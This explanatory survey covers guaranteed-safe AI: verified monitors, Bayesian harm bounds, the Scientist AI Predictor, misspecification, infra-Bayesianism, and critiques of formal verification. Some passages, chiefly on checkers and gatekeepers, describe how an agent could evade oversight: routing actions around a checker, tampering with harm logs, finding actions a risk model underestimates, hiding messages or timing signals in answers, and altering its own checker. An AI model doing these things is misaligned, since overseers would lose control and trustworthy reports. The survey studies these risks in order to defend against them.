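- **Verifier:** a procedure that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification.

For the ordering agent, the world model would describe API X, the network and the supplier. The specification would rule out duplicate orders, and the verifier would check each call before the agent sends it. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build such a system for powerful AI. Each of the three results below proves part of what the system would need, for an agent that doesn't know which description of the world is correct.

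### Model update learning

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, study machines such as cars, where a program chooses an action and physics determines what happens next. An engineer writes a model in the form

start → [(control; physics)*] safe

This means that if the starting condition holds, the machine stays safe however many times the program acts and the physics runs. "Control" defines which actions the program may take in each state, and "physics" is a set of differential equations. The engineer proves the statement in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

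Such a proof is only useful if the real machine behaves like the model. An algorithm called ModelPlex therefore derives two monitors from each model, which are programs that run alongside the agent:

- **The controller monitor** accepts an action only if the model's control part allows it.
- **The model monitor** accepts an observed change only if the model could have produced it.

Engineers often don't know in advance which model is accurate. Model update learning starts with several models, each with its own safety proof, and repeats four steps:

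1. Drop every model whose model monitor rejects the latest observation.
2. List the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
3. Choose one of them, using any reinforcement-learning method.
4. Take the action, observe the new state and the reward, and update the learning method.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked truck at 20 meters per second and has three models of its brakes. In these models, full braking slows the car by 2.5, 4 or 5 meters per second each second, so it needs 80, 50 or 40 meters to stop. While all three models remain, the car must start braking 80 meters from the truck. But if it brakes at a fifth of full force for one second, well before that point, the models predict that it will slow by 0.5, 0.8 or 1 meter per second. If it slows by 0.8, the car drops the other two models and can delay full braking until it is about 46 meters from the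 truck.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the starting models is accurate. The proof shows by induction that at every step the machine is safe and the agent still has the accurate model:

1. Both are true at the start, by assumption.
2. The agent takes only actions that all the remaining models allow, so the accurate model allows the action. The safety proof for that model covers every action it allows, and the world behaves as its equations describe, so the next state is safe.
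3. The accurate model could have produced the observed change, so its monitor accepts the change and the agent keeps the model.

The agent doesn't need to identify the accurate model, because the inaccurate ones only add restrictions. Those restrictions can rule out every action, so the theorem also assumes that at least one action always passes every controller monitor.

Step 3 requires a monitor that accepts every change the accurate model allows. Fulton and Platzer's definition guarantees only the converse, that the model allows every change the monitor accepts. With only that guarantee, the monitor might reject a change the accurate model allows, and the agent might then drop that model. ModelPlex can sometimes prove that the monitor and the model match exactly, which is enough for step 3.

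### When does the agent find the right model?

The agent can also favor actions that distinguish between models, like the tap on the brakes. Fulton and Platzer prove that an agent with a finite set of actions ends up with only the accurate model, with probability 1, under two conditions. In every state, each wrong model must have an action that would refute it and that is safe according to all the models. The agent must also have some fixed positive chance of dropping a model at each step. If that chance is one half and there are four wrong models, the agent needs at most eight steps on average.

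Taking an informative action whenever one exists isn't enough. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, the agent may set a quantity x to 0 or 1, but only once. The three models predict that x will stay constant, grow by 5 per second, or grow at a rate equal to its current value. Suppose that x really stays constant. Setting it to 1 would refute both of the other models, but setting it to 0 refutes only the second, because the third also predicts no growth when x is 0.

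Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on simulated cruise control, where the car has to avoid hitting the one in front. The simulation multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor, which could change between episodes but not during one. In 1,000 training episodes, model update learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method that relies on a single model. Model update learning also earned much more reward.

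The safety proof doesn't cover the code that ran in this experiment. Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's C output into Python and approximated continuous motion with discrete steps. They point out that an existing verified compiler for such models would have removed both sources of doubt.

Permanently dropping a model is risky if the world can change. If the brakes overheat halfway through a drive, the agent may have already dropped the model that is now accurate. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian, and the agent restored the full set of models when the new subtask began. This works if the designer knows when conditions might change.

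The method also needs a short list of models and monitors that give yes-or-no answers, whereas real measurements are noisy and an unknown quantity can take any value in a range. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a team that includes Platzer, address both problems by replacing the list with bounds. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θ × u + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking the train can command and v is its speed, it can certainly stop within

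v² / (2 × (lowest possible θ × B − highest possible φ))

For a train moving at 30 meters per second with B = 1, an agent that knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1 must allow 900 meters. It needs to allow only 529 meters once measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05.

An engineer does the safety proof once, in advance, for all values of the bounds, and must show that tightening a bound can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements contain random noise, each bound has a small chance of being wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues also let the agent learn how best to allocate its total allowance for such errors.

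### A bound on the probability of harm

Some beliefs can't be refuted outright. For instance, a failed call makes a success rate of 95% less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep a posterior over theories. Each theory gives a probability for the next observation and a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They aim to put an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

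The proof follows a quantity W, which is 1 divided by the agent's credence in the true theory. W rises when the evidence happens to favor other theories. Let q_j be the agent's current credence in theory j and L_j(z) the probability that theory j gives to observation z, with q* and L*(z) for the true theory. By Bayes' rule, after observation z,

new W = Σ q_j L_j(z) / (q* × L*(z))

Observation z occurs with probability L*(z), which cancels when we take the average over observations:

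average new W = (1/q*) × Σ q_j × Σ L_j(z) ≤ 1/q* = W

The last step works because the credences add up to 1 and so do each theory's probabilities. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a "supermartingale". For example, suppose the agent gives equal credence to success rates of 95% and 80%, and the true rate is 95%. W starts at 2. A success lowers it to 1.84 and a failure raises it to 5, so its average after one attempt is still 2 (0.95 × 1.84 + 0.05 × 5).

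By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's credence in the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

The agent can now collect a set of plausible theories that will probably always include the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory for which

posterior ≥ α × (combined posterior of this theory and all those ranked above it)

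With α = 0.1 and posteriors of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, it keeps only the top two, because 8% is less than a tenth of 98%. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, since its posterior stays above α and the combined posterior can't exceed 1. Hence

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

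With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time. The observations don't have to be independent, so they can include the results of the agent's own actions.

A drawback is that α usually has to be tiny. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 10% allowance for failure, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001, so a theory with a posterior of one in ten thousand can block an action. The designer must also know how low the true theory's prior might be. This is easy with 1,024 equally likely theories, but not when considering every theory that can be written as a computer program.

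If the observations are independent and all the theories differ, Bengio and colleagues have a version that doesn't need α. The agent finds the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior, and from then on any theory with a higher product must predict at least as much harm. However, the agent can't tell when this happens.

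The bound can also depend on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first order went through, in which case resending it would cause a duplicate. If a single theory covers both possibilities, the probability of harm is 5%. If "the order arrived" and "the order was lost" are separate theories and both are plausible, the bound is 100%.

### The exploding bandit

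Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a "bandit" problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. The agent had ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which of the ten features earned reward, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps. If a reward went above a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous.

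A guardrail rejected any action whose estimated probability of harm was above a limit. The table compares ways of making that estimate, over 10,000 episodes:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory | Almost none with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% | The standard for comparison |
| Average over the posterior | None with a low limit, many with a higher one | Generally lower |
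| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail rejects almost everything |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |

An agent that knows the risks perfectly can still die under a 10% limit on the risk of death, because the limit applies to each action separately. If the agent takes a 10% risk 25 times, it has a 93% chance of dying.

With intermediate values of α, the guardrail behaved much like the simple average. The theorem gives no guarantee for these values, because its lower bound on how often the estimate is high enough, 1 − 1,024 × α, is negative once α exceeds about 0.001. In practice, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true harm probability was 50%, the estimate was usually too low with a large α, so most of the estimates that were high enough were for less dangerous actions.

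The bound may also help if an agent could tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the log records harm" make the same predictions until someone tampers with the log, so no earlier evidence can separate them. With a small enough α, both will probably stay in the plausible set. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

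Bengio and colleagues could calculate everything exactly because they used only 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, they expect to need neural networks to estimate the posterior, and finding the plausible set is much harder than that. An agent that proposes actions might also learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

A general-purpose guardrail would need to estimate the probability of harm from any action described in words. A language model that has learned to imitate or please people may not give its best estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI to avoid this problem. Its core, the Predictor, takes a question and its context and returns a probability. Separate code, the Scaffold, decides whether to release the answer.

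The Predictor learns from records that separate observed facts from people's claims. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proved statements count as observed facts. Everything else is recorded as a "communication act", which states who said it, where and when. If the supplier emails that API X is overloaded, the record is "the supplier's email stated that API X is overloaded".

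The Predictor can still form a belief about whether API X is overloaded by treating "API X is overloaded" as an unobserved statement that might explain the email. A companion model, the Explainer, proposes such explanations, and for every claim it must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor is therefore trained to estimate both whether people would make a claim and whether the claim is true.

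The training target is the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of records. The training loss must be zero if the Predictor's answers match that posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Nothing in training may reward a Predictor for what its answers cause. For example, developers may choose a version because it best fits the records, but not because its forecasts led to better results in use. The Predictor still learns to predict the effects of releasing its own answers, and the Scaffold uses these predictions to withhold any answer whose release would raise the log odds of a specified harm by too much, compared with giving no answer.

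### What the theorem bounds

Training involves chance, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

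P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random starting distribution, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would produce a dangerous Predictor at most one time in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. The dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. Showing that C × R is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice.

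They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages, so the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors probably wouldn't be independent. A Predictor with one false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could approve thousands of harmful messages. Bengio and colleagues raise a form of this problem when they warn that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

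They argue that C is small because training includes no signal about consequences and so doesn't directly favor dangerous Predictors. Researchers could test this part of the argument by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though a search that found none wouldn't confirm it.

A simpler result, which does not use C or R, is that the system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. The theorem is meant to cover the time before the Predictor converges.

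### Limits, objections and replies

The theorem measures safety relative to the posterior, not to the world. If the records contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low probability of harm to its release, and a Predictor that approves the release then counts as safe. The argument also assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers. This assumption may fail because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

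Bengio and colleagues also state what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. If software filed the supplier's email as an observed fact, the Predictor would treat a mistaken claim as true. The paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

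Bengio and colleagues answer the objection, one of several, that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that the training records are fixed, so a Predictor gets no credit for changing what happens later. Its effects on the world can appear only in the records for a later training run. The theorem covers a single run, so a developer who repeatedly retrains on the results of earlier predictions would need a further argument.

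A prediction can also make itself false, for example when many copies of the ordering agent overload API X because they expect it to cope. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate what would happen if the Scaffold released each possible figure. The Scaffold then looks for a figure that would still be right once released. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that this moves the problem of choosing from the Predictor to the Scaffold. It also suggests estimating harm as a range of probabilities and using the upper end to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer.

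Critics may also doubt that the Predictor can learn what "true" means in fields such as politics, where nearly every record is a claim. Bengio and colleagues reply that one underlying fact can explain many people's claims at once, so the Predictor should find it useful to represent facts separately from claims. They treat this as a premise that experiments must check.

The hardest objection is that a neural network might contain information about a danger that never appears in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to express its reasons as sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences feed into the final answer. A misleading explanation should then conflict with other answers and raise the training loss. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network may represent things it can't put into sentences. *AI Safety* (2026)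 makes a broader proposal to reduce reliance on the Predictor by combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

### The three results compared

| Result | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What the researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update learning | The agent never reaches an unsafe state | One starting model is accurate, its monitor never wrongly rejects it, and some action is always safe under every remaining model | Driving simulations with hand-translated monitors |
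| Bayesian harm bound | With probability at least 1 − δ, no action is ever more likely to cause harm than the worst plausible theory predicts | The true theory is on the list, its prior is above α/δ, and the agent computes the posterior exactly | A simulated bandit with 1,024 reward lists |
| Scientist AI Predictor | Training produces a dangerous Predictor with probability at most C × R | C × R is small, the posterior recognizes the relevant harms, and software can sort facts from claims | A mathematical framework, with no trained Predictor |

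The guarantees get weaker as they cover a wider range of situations. Fulton and Platzer can rule out crashes because engineers can write equations for a car's motion and define a crash precisely. The Scientist AI proposal covers anything people can describe in words, but its theorem depends on two numbers that nobody can yet calculate.

### Where guaranteed safe AI stands

The largest attempt to put Dalrymple's proposal into practice, the Safeguarded AI program, has moved away from its original goal. ARIA, a British government research agency, launched the program in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It now has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, the original aims were to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI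 should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In late 2025, ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modeling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he now advises the program.

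Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The program now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software along with machine-checked proofs that it is correct. The planned tools would still check at run time whether observations fit the world model, much as ModelPlex monitors do, and would still support specifications that limit how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

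The wider research problem is still open. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described verifiable world models as hard to build, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists them as a research area. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there. It probably also helps that engineers can specify a firewall's inputs and outputs much more precisely than the behavior of a whole power grid.

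## Which assumptions do the proofs rest on?

If an assumption behind a proof is false, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the agent. The agent can detect some false assumptions, but others leave no trace in its store.

### The truth is among the hypotheses

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives them equal credence. The coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 70% by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favor of 70% are

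3.5⁵⁰ × 0.375⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1

The agent is now almost certain of something false.

Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where such an agent ends up. His result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise per observation for someone who believes a hypothesis, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities:

D = Σ g(y) × log₂(g(y) / p(y))

Here g(y) is the true probability of observation y, and p(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. For the fair coin, D is 0.13 bits for the 70% hypothesis and 0.32 bits for the 20% one. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes Berk's analysis of independent observations, in which the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence if there is only one such hypothesis.

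If two hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by ten or so, and a difference of ten gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for whichever hypothesis is ahead. The lead keeps changing, so the agent is confident of one false hypothesis and later of the other.

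*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The extended result needs technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition is not enough.

An agent can also get the right estimate but misjudge how precise it is. Suppose the ordering agent calls API X in bursts of ten, and each burst succeeds or fails as a whole. If the agent treats the calls as independent, its estimate still approaches the true success rate. But 1,000 calls contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, so its credible intervals should be about 3.2 times as wide as they are. Its 95% intervals contain the true rate only about 46% of the time. More calls don't fix this, because the interval and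 the typical error shrink at the same rate. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that credible intervals lose their usual coverage when the model is wrong.

More data can even make matters worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted standard regression models, which assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, to data where it wasn't. As the sample grew, the posterior favored more and more complex models. Their remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power w, which it learns from the data:

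posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w below 1, each observation counts for less. Setting w to 0.5 in the coin example cuts the odds from 800,000 to 1 to about 900 to 1. This makes the agent less overconfident, but it doesn't add the missing hypothesis. At any fixed w, the odds still grow without limit.

The agent can detect the problem with the coin if it tests the hypothesis instead of only comparing it with its rival. The 70% hypothesis predicts 70 heads, give or take 4.6, so 50 heads fits it very badly. Similarly, an agent that uses model update learning knows that its list was wrong if its monitors have rejected every model. But no test detects every problem, as the rock-paper-scissors robot showed.

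Adding hypotheses would solve the problem for the coin, but not for the world as a whole. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store even one complete and accurate description of it. The problem is harder when the world includes other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if both players use strategies outside the class, both assumptions are false.

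### Partial descriptions and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones. A partial hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action. The world may follow any distribution in the set, and may switch between them in response to what the agent has done.

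For example, one hypothesis might be that every call to API X has at least a 60% chance of success, whatever came before. This can be true even if outages come in runs for reasons the agent can't model. If a successful order saves $20 over the backup supplier and a failed one costs $5, calling API X has a worst-case expected gain of 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $5 = $10. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected gain, so it calls API X.

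The guarantees limit the agent's regret:

regret = T × V* − expected total reward over T rounds

V* is the highest reward an agent can guarantee if it already knows which partial hypothesis is true. In this example, V* is $10 per order. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall from $10 becomes ten times smaller when there are a hundred times as many orders.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved bounds of this kind for a broad class of problems. For reinforcement learning in repeated episodes with a limited number of states, their bound grows as √T, whereas the previous one grew as T^(2/3). However, their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

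Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations. A simpler version of their method, with a T^(2/3) bound, works like this:

1. Keep a set of average outcomes that seem possible for each action.
2. Choose the action with the best worst case in that set, and repeat it for a block of rounds. (If the set is empty for some action, try that action first.)
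3. Average the outcomes over the block.
4. If the average lies outside the set, enlarge the set to include it.

They prove that the set rarely needs enlarging, so the agent soon stops being surprised. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, built for small problems in which the agent's situation doesn't change between choices. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their expected reward as a fixed offset instead of discarding it, so its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. It had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learning agents in an environment with uncertainty that the agents couldn't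 reduce to probabilities.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption but still requires one of the partial hypotheses to be true. If the chance of success drops to 30% for an hour, the 60% hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer holds. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true but guarantees less. If the hypothesis allows API X to have any success rate, the worst case for a call is a loss of $5, so the agent will always use the backup supplier. Regret bounds also allow the agent to make mistakes while it learns, which is fine when a mistake costs $5 but not when it can't be undone.

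### Entries mean what the proof assumes

A theorem about the store treats "API X is up" as a symbol that is either true or false. The theorem doesn't cover whatever connects that symbol to the actual service.

A sensor can break the connection between an agent's entry and what the entry describes. Suppose the agent counts API X as up whenever a reply arrives, and the network provider installs a cache that answers repeated requests from saved copies. Replies keep coming after API X has failed, so the entry now depends on whether the cache is working. The agent can detect this by putting a random number in its request and checking that the reply contains it, because a copy saved earlier would not.

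Mistakes in reading text are harder for the agent itself to detect. A language model might read "Some customers may see delays this afternoon" and record "API X is overloaded" or "deliveries will be late", and the wrong entry looks as well formed as the right one. The mistakes also may not average out, because a model that misreads a phrase in the supplier's standard email may misread it every time. The agent could record the sentence as the supplier's statement, as in the Scientist AI proposal, but it would still have to interpret the sentence later.

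An operator can measure such errors by having people compare a random sample of entries with the original texts. If 200 entries contain no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%. This bound applies only to texts like those in the sample, so texts from a supplier with a different style need a new check.

A concept can also stop fitting the world. Suppose the supplier splits API X into a European and an Asian service, and only the European one is working. "API X is up" is then not clearly true or false. If the agent's calls alternate between the two services, it sees a 50% success rate and may conclude that API X has become unreliable, though each service is behaving predictably. To discover the split, the agent has to record which service each call went to, which it had no reason to do when it treated API X as a single service.

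*Embedded Agency* uses the term "ontological crisis" for an agent's discovery that its model, or even its goal, relies on concepts that don't match the real world. An agent with the goal "never place a duplicate order" faces such a crisis if the supplier starts merging and splitting orders. The agent could keep several models at different levels of detail and translate between them, but *Embedded Agency* lists this as an open problem. In the meantime, a designer can have the agent ask a person when several entries become unreliable at once.

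### The part that acts obeys the store

A neural policy can be given as input that the first order's outcome is unknown and still send the order again, much as some agents ignored the lessons in their memory. Tests can estimate how often this happens but can't show that it never will.

A checker makes this assumption unnecessary. It is ordinary code that sits between the policy and the outside world and lets an action through only if the action meets the specification. Steve Omohundro describes such a checker, which he calls a "gatekeeper", in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI system must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. The system that produces the action can then be arbitrarily large and opaque.

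However, the designer must now assume that every action goes through the checker. If the agent can also send email, it can place an order without going through the checker. The operator can look for such gaps by comparing the supplier's invoices with the checker's log, but only after an order has been placed. The checker also relies on the store, so if an entry wrongly lists the first order as lost, the checker will approve a duplicate.

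Blocking an action must itself be safe. Waiting is usually safe for an agent that places orders, but not for a car moving at 20 meters per second. For such cases, Ammann's reply describes a design with two controllers, a capable but unverified one and a simple one that engineers trust. The checker tests only whether the simple controller could still recover after the next couple of steps. Suppose the simple controller needs 40 meters to stop the car and each step lasts a second. The capable controller can drive at a steady speed until the car is within 80 meters of an obstacle. At that point, two more steps would leave less than 40 meters, so the simple controller takes over at the next step.

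An approved answer could also contain a hidden message to its reader. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter noted that the time the system takes to answer might convey more.

### The agent can trust its own reasoning

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) limits what an agent that reasons by proof can prove about the soundness of its own reasoning. If a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, it can't prove its own consistency.

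Löb's theorem (1955) is more general. Write □P for "the system proves P". Then:

if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is a contradiction. Because a contradiction is false, the statement then means that the contradiction is not provable, so the system is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove a contradiction.

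Löb's theorem causes trouble when an agent designs its successor. Suppose the successor will use the same formal system and act only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve this design, the agent wants to prove "if my successor proves that the action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to do its successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one. *Embedded Agency* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each successor in a chain would have a weaker system than the one before.

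Reasoning about oneself can also go wrong even when every step is valid. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 pays $5, and taking the $10 pays $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
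3. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, and it takes the $5.

The agent can't learn to avoid this problem, because it never takes the $10 and sees what happens. A designer can prevent the problem by having a separate model predict the payoffs without using any facts about which action the agent will choose.

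Neither theorem stops an agent from proving ordinary facts about its own code, such as that its update function computes Bayes' rule, or from being confident in its own reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any given proof length, a logical inductor comes to give a probability near 1 to the claim that its axioms lead to no contradiction within that length.

Verifying the agent from outside avoids much of the problem. Engineers can use a proof assistant to prove that the agent's program never sends an order without the checker's approval. This is a claim about one piece of code, so the agent doesn't have to prove that everything it can prove is true. The engineers do have to assume that the proof assistant is consistent, just as mathematicians routinely assume that their axioms are. If the agent can rewrite itself, each new version needs its own proof, and the agent must not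 be able to change the checker.

An agent may not have time to check itself, even where doing so is logically possible. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete.

### The specification captures what matters

An ordering agent can satisfy "never place a duplicate order" by placing no orders, or by ordering the same bolts again under a second part number. The agent can't detect such gaps by checking its actions against the specification, because the specification itself is wrong. People have to find them, and Ammann suggests that AI systems could help by generating surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

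In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. A proof usually connects the program to the specification. People disagree about whether proofs can show anything useful about reality.

### Can guarantees reach the physical world?

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Omohundro reasons that capable AI systems will find and exploit any flaw in the systems around them, and that a complex system is very unlikely to be flawless unless someone has proved that it is. It is hard to prove things about neural networks, but Tegmark describes a way around this in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a small network to add numbers, automatically extracted the algorithm it had learned as Python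 code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He also proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the more general design.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

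Dickson also argues that nobody can build or fill in the necessary models. A leading cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping a millionth of a human brain.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Engineers can prove that a machine won't overheat by showing that its temperature stays below some limit, without predicting the exact temperature. Such a proof can use a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The car with three brake models in the previous section worked this way, since it stayed safe whichever model was accurate. Ammann also argues that a proof can put a limit on a probability, for example by showing that the chance of a failure is at most 1%, so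 the choice isn't only between certainty and mere estimates.

This reply seems right in principle, but a sound model can still be useless. For example, a model in which the brakes might not work at all is sound, but it rules out driving. The reply helps in practice only if someone can build models that are both sound and narrow enough to allow useful actions.

How hard a proof is, and what it guarantees, depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro gave the example of a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make anything dangerous. Dickson took this to require simulating a virus in a human body for years, and Hatfield-Dodds said it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that the machine only has to refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that it does, but they would be relying on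 the board to approve only harmless sequences.

In a third version, Ammann proposes checking whether any protein from a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would wrongly rule out some gene therapies but wouldn't require simulating a body. Ammann admits that it is beyond current abilities.

Nobody has a convincing model of this kind for human behavior. One reader asked Ammann how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can manipulate people, but conceded that nobody knows the number. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for uses such as power grids and supply chains.

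Hatfield-Dodds wasn't persuaded by Ammann's reply. He complained in a comment that advocates restrict themselves to closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but appeal to the dangers of general AI to argue that they are important. He called the proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this criticism unfair because the proposal was less than a year old.

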